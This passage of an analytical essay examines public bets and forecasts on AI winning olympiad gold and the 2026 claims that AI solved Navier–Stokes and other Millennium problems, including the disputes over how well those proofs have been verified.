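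The choice of topic also favoured Yudkowsky, who had picked the olympiad because Christiano's confidence seemed most excessive to him there. The two had also looked for something Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he would be equally exposed, but found nothing that would resolve in time. A forecaster will tend to lose more often than his general accuracy would suggest if his opponent chooses which of his opinions to bet against.

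### The hardest problem

Christiano also gave less than a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any of the four olympiads under the same conditions, a forecast he regarded as closer to his real belief. To avoid later arguments about which problem was hardest, he defined it as Problem 6, unless Problem 6 was geometry, or Problem 6 was algebra and Problem 3 was combinatorics. In those cases, it would be Problem 3.

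No AI came close in 2022 or 2023. The other two years went as follows.

| Year | Problem 3 | Problem 6 | Hardest under the rule | Did an AI solve it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Combinatorics | Algebra | Problem 3 | No |
| 2025 | Number theory | Combinatorics | Problem 6 | No |

The forecast held, but the rule's exception for combinatorics mattered in 2024. AlphaProof solved Problem 6 that year, so if Christiano had simply written "Problem 6", he would have had to rely on the time limit, which DeepMind's systems had exceeded. He included the exception because he expected algebra, but not combinatorics, to suit machines. Evan Chen's difficulty ratings also support it, since DeepMind's systems solved the problem rated 40 and failed the one rated 45.

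The 2025 failure is weaker evidence for his view. Epoch AI points out that the unsolved problem was much harder than the hardest one AlphaProof had solved, so a system that could solve a typical Problem 6 might still have failed. The forecast would probably have been wrong if it had covered one more olympiad, since Huawei and RedNote reported perfect scores in July 2026, a year after the forecast's deadline.

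In 2022, several readers questioned Christiano's 4% forecast, some because it seemed too high and others because it seemed too low. One pointed out that a problem can be hard for students but trivial for a machine, as with the hard problem of 2005, an inequality that a suitable program could prove in one line. Christiano took this seriously and thought there might be a 10% chance of an inequality like that in the hardest position during the four years, and a 50% chance that a serious effort would then solve it. Together these give a 5% chance, which is more than his forecast even without counting other ways for an AI to succeed.

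A former jury member of the Romanian Master of Mathematics, another school contest, thought Christiano was more likely to be wrong in the opposite direction, and that gold was far easier than he supposed. The commenter argued that a program with dedicated tools for geometry, equations and easy combinatorics might score 35 points on the 2015 olympiad and still have no hope on the combinatorics in Problem 6. In 2025, AI systems scored 35 points and failed only on Problem 6, which was again combinatorics, although they were language models writing prose rather than a set of dedicated tools.

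Christiano was also right about the hardest problem but gained almost nothing, because Yudkowsky never gave a probability when invited to bet on it. If Yudkowsky had said 16%, as he did for gold, Christiano would have gained log₂(96/84), or about 0.19 bits, recovering about a fifth of his loss on the gold bet.

*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* calls the outcome of the bet less than clear-cut because Christiano had mainly doubted that an AI could solve the hardest problem. That describes his thinking fairly. He had mainly worried that a traditional theorem prover would get gold in a year when four solutions were enough, and he thought it very unlikely that a language model could do hard combinatorics. But he had also estimated the probability of gold itself, and his estimate was too low.

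### What Christiano said he would conclude

The most unusual part of the 2022 post is a list of how Christiano would change his mind if he lost the bet. People usually interpret a result after seeing it, when they can choose a reading that suits them.

He said that gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. Transformative AI means, roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Gold might also raise his probability of a hard takeoff, an abrupt leap to AI far beyond human ability, from 30% to 50%. He would also take it as a sign that his forecasts in general were too narrow.

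He made the second change because a gold would suggest that AI progress depends more on when people choose to put in the engineering effort than on steady gains from larger models. The actual result only partly fits this. OpenAI's team was three people who had begun a few months earlier, which makes the gold look like the quick result of a small effort. But they started from reasoning models that the company had been improving for well over a year, and DeepMind had come within a point of gold the summer before.

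Christiano had also said that he would change his probabilities less if an AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems. That happened, so by his own rule his probability for 2040 should be between 25% and 40%, other things being equal.

The arithmetic also shows that much of this change should have come before July 2025. If gold would take him to 40% and he thought gold had an 8% chance, then a failure had to take him to about 23.7%, because

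0.08 × 40% + 0.92 × 23.7% ≈ 25%.

Three days before the exams, Manifold traders put the chance of gold at 45%. Someone who accepted both that estimate and Christiano's figures would already have been at 0.45 × 40% + 0.55 × 23.7%, or about 31%. Winning gold would then have raised this by only about nine points, to 40%.

Neither man seems to have published an account of how he updated after the result. The closest is a remark in Christiano's conditions on Manifold, written before the exams, that public progress in mathematics over the past four years had been "near the 90th percentile" of what he expected. This is about as surprising as an event he had given an 8% or 10% chance, so he was apparently close to conceding the point before he lost the bet. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* remarks that many people had by then gone far past a 40% probability by 2040, and gave that probability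 to dates like 2029.

### $500 at even odds

Early in 2023, a member of the forum LessWrong bet Michael Vassar, a former president of the Singularity Institute, $500 that an AI would win olympiad gold by 2026. The bet used the terms of the Metaculus question, except that the AI did not have to be open-source. Only the most recent olympiad counted, so that nobody could win the bet with a model trained on the problems. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed to decide any dispute.

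The July 2025 results met those terms ahead of the deadline. In July 2024, after DeepMind's silver-level score, the winner had already written that victory looked very likely. Neither side seems to have announced the payment.

This bet was a stronger commitment than Christiano and Yudkowsky's because it involved real money, but it reveals less about what each person believed. At even odds, an outsider can infer only that one person thought gold more likely than not and the other thought it less likely. The loser might have given it a 45% chance or a 2% chance. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed, but they were on the same side of 50%, so they could not have made this bet with each other.

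The winner reasoned that a language model could guide a search for proofs, and that the system could improve by practising against a proof checker, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero had learned board games by playing itself. That is a good description of AlphaProof, which won silver, but the gold-level systems of 2025 did not use a proof checker.

The winner also hoped that gold would persuade people that humans had no fundamental advantage left in reasoning. Several commenters had already rejected that conclusion. One expected that AI would soon be extremely good at mathematics but still incompetent at most real-world tasks, as AlphaZero was. Someone with that view could lose the $500 without changing their broader views about AI. Another commenter, apparently Christiano, took a middle position. He described olympiad problems as significantly easier than research but not very far from it, and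 said that a gold in 2023 would have made him expect transformative AI well before 2030.

The public is also more likely to hear about winning bets, because people who lost have less reason to mention theirs. After the result, Mikhail Samin, who works on AI risk, wrote in a post reprinted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* that he had bet in 2023, at a probability above 70%, that AI would win gold by 2027.

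### Litt and Besiroglu on research papers

Daniel Litt and Tamay Besiroglu have a bet, still open, on whether AI can produce papers as good as the year's best by 2030, a much harder target than olympiad gold. Litt originally gave this a 25% chance, or odds of three to one against.

By February 2026, Litt expected to lose, which put his probability above 50%. His odds in favour of AI had at least tripled with about four years to go, a larger change than the doubling Christiano had planned for olympiad gold. Litt announced this change before he had to concede. If he loses, his 25% forecast will carry a penalty of 2 bits, less than the penalty for either Christiano's or Yudkowsky's forecast on olympiad gold.

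Litt might still win his bet, because AI could remain very strong at some parts of mathematics and weak at others for years. Epoch AI's January 2026 interview with him, *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, is named for this possibility. A model that proves difficult statements but can't identify which questions are worth asking could solve many open problems without writing one of the year's best papers, unless a person supplied the question.

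Deciding who won the bet may also be harder than it was for the olympiad. Christiano needed a page of conditions even though the IMO publishes its problems, its time limits and an exact cutoff for gold. The best papers of a year have no such cutoff, and mathematicians can take years to agree on how important a paper is.

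## What the developers themselves expected

Two OpenAI researchers nearly made another bet on the 2025 olympiad. About two months before the contest, Noam Brown told a colleague he was willing to bet that the company's model would get gold. The colleague thought there was "really no chance" and said he would gladly take two-to-one odds against it, but he declined to bet because he didn't want to be seen betting against his own company's team. Brown told the story in late July 2025 on a Sequoia Capital podcast, *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, alongside his two teammates, Alexander Wei and Sheryl Hsu. The two-to-one odds seem to be the closest anyone at OpenAI or Google DeepMind came to giving a probability for the result beforehand.

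### Two-to-one against

At these odds, the colleague would have risked $2 to win $1. If he gave gold a probability p, his average gain in dollars would have been

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 2 = 1 − 3p,

which is positive only when p is below one third. Brown read the offer the same way. The result was therefore a surprise of at least 1.6 bits for the colleague, and probably more, since people don't usually describe a 30% chance as no chance. If he really thought 10%, it was 3.3 bits.

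Brown's own estimate is less clear. Taking the other side of that bet made sense if he thought gold was more than 33% likely, and he didn't say which odds he would have accepted. The two men's estimates could have been as close as 30% and 36%.

In the last weeks before the contest, traders betting play money on Manifold put the chance of gold at about 43%. They were betting on any company's system, while the colleague was talking only about OpenAI's, so he could have agreed with them even though he seemed less optimistic. If he gave OpenAI a 10% chance and treated the other companies' chances as independent, the others would need a combined chance of 37% to bring the total to 43%. That is plausible, since DeepMind had missed gold by one point the year before.

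### From "really unlikely" to a strong shot

In Wei's first week at OpenAI, Brown asked him when a model would win an olympiad gold medal. Wei thought it "really unlikely in 2025". He didn't give the date of the conversation, so we can't tell how far ahead he was looking.

Wei had underestimated progress before. In 2021, his doctoral supervisor, Jacob Steinhardt, had him forecast AI's mathematical progress up to July 2025. Wei predicted a score of 30% on the MATH benchmark and thought everyone else was too optimistic. Google's Minerva passed that figure about three years early, scoring 50.3% in mid-2022. Wei disclosed his forecast in the olympiad announcement, where a low number made the result look better. It is still the best evidence of his earlier expectations, because it has a number and a date, and Steinhardt could have corrected him if he had misreported it. But Wei made the forecast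 as a student, without access to a company's unreleased models.

By the team's account, the ideas started coming together around January 2025, about six months before the podcast. Wei had a new technique that he thought could help a lot. He met "a decent amount of skepticism" from colleagues, according to Brown, but OpenAI let him pursue it. As the technique began to improve results on tasks that are hard to check automatically, more colleagues became interested, though some still had doubts. The push to be ready for that summer's olympiad lasted only about two months, and Wei described it to Scientific American as a "mad dash".

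Hsu recalled that the mood "wasn't super optimistic". A month or two before the contest, she said, the model seemed to need quite a bit of improvement. She changed her mind after a long run on the team's internal test problems that gave the model much more time to work. After Wei graded the answers, Hsu thought gold might be within reach. Wei said that by the contest the team felt it had a strong chance but was not certain.

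The table sets this account beside what outsiders could see. The dates before July are approximate.

| Time in 2025 | Inside OpenAI | Who could know | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Ideas for the technique | Wei and colleagues he told | o3's December scores, DeepMind's 2024 silver-level result |
| Spring | Better results on hard-to-check tasks | A wider group, some still doubtful | Public models solving two of six USAMO problems |
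| Mid-May | Decision to try for gold | The team of three and interested colleagues | Google's report that Deep Think had solved a third USAMO problem |
| June or early July | Good results on the internal test | Mainly the team | Manifold at about 43% to 45% |
| After each exam | Proofs, which Wei checked himself | The team, then its graders | None |
| 19 July | Announcement | Everyone | Score and full proofs |

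On the day of the announcement, Brown wrote that people at a leading AI company usually know what the best models can do "months before anyone else", but that this result surprised many researchers at OpenAI too (Willison reprints the thread). Most of the company's staff therefore had almost none of their usual advance knowledge. The team itself had good reason to expect gold perhaps a few weeks before the public did, and it learned the actual score only a few days before everyone else.

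The developers' lead in access lasted much longer. Outsiders knew from July 2025 that such systems existed, but most couldn't try one. In March 2026, several of the best public models were still far behind DeepMind's.

Even if the team had known exactly how good the model was, they couldn't have been sure it would get gold, because they didn't know which problems the jury would choose. Wei said that some sets of problems would favour the models over the students and others would favour the students. He placed the 2025 paper in between, but by Evan Chen's difficulty ratings it was unusually favourable to the models. A system that could solve only the problems rated 25 or less would have won gold that year but in none of the previous ten. Someone who knew the model was exactly that good could reasonably have put its chance of gold at about 8%, using the common rule that something that has failed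 ten times out of ten has a 1 in 12 chance of succeeding next time. If the model was better than that, the estimate should have been higher. Either way, the doubtful colleague may have judged the model's ability correctly but not expected such a favourable exam.

Outsiders also seem to have made little use of some information the team had made public. Wei said on the podcast that in OpenAI's own tests the model was better at Putnam problems than at olympiad problems. Four months later, the median Metaculus forecast for a perfect Putnam score was still March 2028.

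### How far to trust the recollections

Nearly all of this evidence comes from three people describing their own success afterward. The podcast's host was a partner at a venture capital firm that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pitched the company to in 2021. The team and the company both benefit from a story in which a tiny team proves its doubters wrong. The colleague who declined the bet is unnamed and hasn't given his side, and nobody has published a probability estimate written down at the time.

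Some evidence supports the account. Hindsight usually makes people remember having expected what happened, but Wei remembers thinking gold unlikely. Brown made his remark about surprised researchers publicly on the day of the announcement, when hundreds of colleagues could have contradicted it. The three descriptions of the mood differ, but they are compatible if confidence rose quickly during the last two months. It is reasonable to believe that in the spring of 2025 many people at OpenAI did not expect gold, though "wasn't super optimistic" is too vague to turn into a percentage.

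### Google DeepMind, and OpenAI before o3

Google DeepMind doesn't seem to have published a dated forecast of its 2025 olympiad score. It had reported Deep Think's USAMO results in May, and olympiad coordinators marked its proofs, which suggests that it thought a good result quite possible. But a company risks little by taking part if it can stay silent after a poor score, so DeepMind could have done the same whether its chance of gold was 30% or 90%.

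There doesn't seem to be a dated forecast from OpenAI for o3's scores either. The company had commissioned 300 FrontierMath problems, which suggests that it didn't expect its models to stay at 2% for many years, but doesn't indicate when it expected progress. Brown said that staff generally know about new capabilities months ahead and presented the olympiad result as an exception, so they may well have known about o3's capabilities months ahead too.

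The best evidence of foresight at OpenAI concerns the method. The podcast's host, Sonya Huang, recalled that before Brown joined the company he was already talking about what would happen if a model could think for hours, based on his work on game-playing AI. Before OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, a Stanford mathematics professor wrote to Brown proposing that they work on hard problems together. Brown replied, without giving a date, that general reasoning had to improve first and would eventually help with such problems. He was right about the approach, which none of the four mathematicians Epoch AI interviewed had mentioned. The professor has sent him the same problem after every new reasoning model. In July 2025 the olympiad model still couldn't solve it, although it was the first model to answer that it couldn't.

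### Developers who expected success

Huang also remembered that olympiad gold was on the fundraising slides Altman showed her firm in 2021, when it seemed "really far away" to her. The slides show that OpenAI considered gold worth pursuing. To judge Altman's forecasting, we would need to know what date he gave for it, if any, and all the other goals in the presentation, including the ones OpenAI never reached.

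The IMO Grand Challenge of 2019 has the same limitation. The researchers behind it thought gold was a suitable target for AI and wrote rules for deciding whether a system had achieved it, but that doesn't show when they expected it to happen.

In 2020, Christian Szegedy, then a researcher at Google, projected that computers would overtake people at proving theorems by 2030. That would be a much larger achievement than olympiad gold, so the scores of July 2025 don't confirm his projection. But someone who expected it by 2030 would presumably have expected computers to solve school-level problems some years earlier, and would have been less surprised by the olympiad result than Wei was.

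### "Still very far away"

After the olympiad, Huang asked Wei on the podcast whether AI would be solving Millennium Prize Problems by the same time the following year. Wei answered that those were "still very far away". July 2026 passed without a claimed solution, but OpenAI announced one on 8 September, a little over thirteen months after the podcast.

Wei based his answer on how long problems take people to solve, the measure he had used in the announcement. He estimated around 1,500 hours for a research result and tens or hundreds of thousands of hours for a Millennium problem, compared with an hour and a half for an olympiad problem.

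Wei's own figures allow a faster forecast than the one he gave. AI had taken about two years to go from grade-school questions, which take a person about 0.1 minutes, to olympiad problems, which take about 100 minutes. That is a 1,000-fold increase, or a doubling every 2.4 months. If the trend had continued, by mid-2027 models would have reached problems that take a person 1,500 hours, with 10,000 hours following in early 2028 and 100,000 hours in autumn 2028. This calculation is very crude, and Wei had good reason not to trust it, because human working time is a poor guide to what machines find hard. Even so, OpenAI's claim came about a year and a half before the earliest date the calculation gives for a Millennium problem.

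Brown expected testing to slow progress down, because each test of a model that has to think for 1,500 hours would take that long, or about two months. The system behind the September claim avoided this delay by running many agents (copies of a model that can use tools and send each other messages) at the same time. If 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours that OpenAI reports, they would have done 880,000 hours of work. The olympiad team had already used several agents in parallel but apparently didn't expect the approach to go so far so soon.

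### What OpenAI claimed in September 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves. For a fluid that can't be compressed, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0,

where u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (its internal friction) and f any outside force, such as stirring. The Millennium problem asks whether a flow that starts smoothly must always stay smooth. The alternative is a blow-up, in which the speed grows without limit within a finite time.

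Proving any one of four statements would settle the official Navier–Stokes problem. Statements A and B are that smooth flows without an outside force stay smooth, while C and D are that a flow can break down, with a smooth outside force allowed. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company's system proved C and D by constructing a blow-up in a fluid that starts at rest.

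Allowing a force may seem to make this easy. For any flow, one can rearrange the equation to find the force that would produce it:

f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u − νΔu + ∇p.

But when the velocity grows without limit, the terms on the right generally do too, which makes the force infinite. The hard part is finding a flow in which the growing terms cancel precisely enough to keep the force smooth. OpenAI's solution is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches into a thin strand as it speeds up, while its total energy stays finite.

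OpenAI's timeline makes it unlikely that anyone there predicted this. The company began training the model on 28 August 2026, eleven days before the announcement. On 1 September it heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. Because of these rumours and the model's strong test results, it tried the model on all the open ones. Nearly 100 agents then settled a related question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI writes that this "surprised us". It moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes, and they finished on 5 September.

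The rumours were about Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. OpenAI contacted them after finishing its own work and learned that they had solved a version of the Euler problem that includes an external force. OpenAI's researchers had started work partly because they overestimated what others had achieved. Insiders had known more than the public about the olympiad, but here they acted on gossip from outside the company and had a useful result only days before everyone else heard about it.

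How much people helped also matters for forecasts. OpenAI's researchers chose the problems, assigned different statements to different groups of agents, and gave the Navier–Stokes groups the Euler solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect each group's most useful ideas and pass them to the others. Daniel Litt had predicted that AI wouldn't solve a Millennium problem on its own within ten years, and he could reasonably argue that the AI didn't quite do this on its own.

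Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had drawn on his and Alpöge's work, including drafts they had kept in Codex. In its announcement, OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen the work, but said it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports a firmer denial, saying that OpenAI's own investigation ruled out any influence from what Buckmaster had typed into Codex.

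### What people have checked

OpenAI published a written proof and a version in Lean. The written paper is 166 pages long, according to Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*. In September, the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink told Science News that he didn't think anyone had completely verified it, "certainly not on the human side".

On 6 October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argued in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean proof isn't a translation of the written one. They illustrated the problem with an easy exercise, proving that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. The model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean accepted its proof even though the one they had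 supplied was wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written proof and the Lean version of OpenAI's work. One step in the paper bounds a function's derivatives using four more derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem needs five because it uses a different calculation. The two versions also differ in an estimate of the effect of pressure and in the argument for it. Bastounis and colleagues say the written proof needs ordinary peer review because the Lean check doesn't verify it, but they don't claim the proof is wrong.

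This probably doesn't threaten the main result. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, one has passed a computer check, and people have not finished reading the other.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". Its rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years and to be generally accepted by mathematicians. OpenAI has said it doesn't intend to claim the prize. In early December, UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, relaying a BBC report, still said people hadn't verified the solution as confidently as a more recent proof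 of the Riemann hypothesis.

According to Scientific American, most experts usually write the problem without an outside force because they assume that the force doesn't affect whether a blow-up occurs. OpenAI's result uses a force, so it answers the official question but leaves open the version that many specialists have in mind. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming a blow-up without a force. They hadn't yet released a file of numerical data needed to check a key step, according to Hindustan Times, so nobody outside the team could fully check the claim.

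AI has helped make progress on two other Millennium problems since Wei's remark. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that on 10 November five physicists convened by OpenAI accepted its model's proof of one half of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the equations behind particle physics. The other half remains open. Ten days later, Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's Claude. The next day, two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof.

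Outsiders hadn't expected another Millennium problem to be solved so soon either, even after the Navier–Stokes announcement. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that superforecasters had given a 10% chance of this happening by the end of 2026. The certified proof would count if it meets the conditions of their question.
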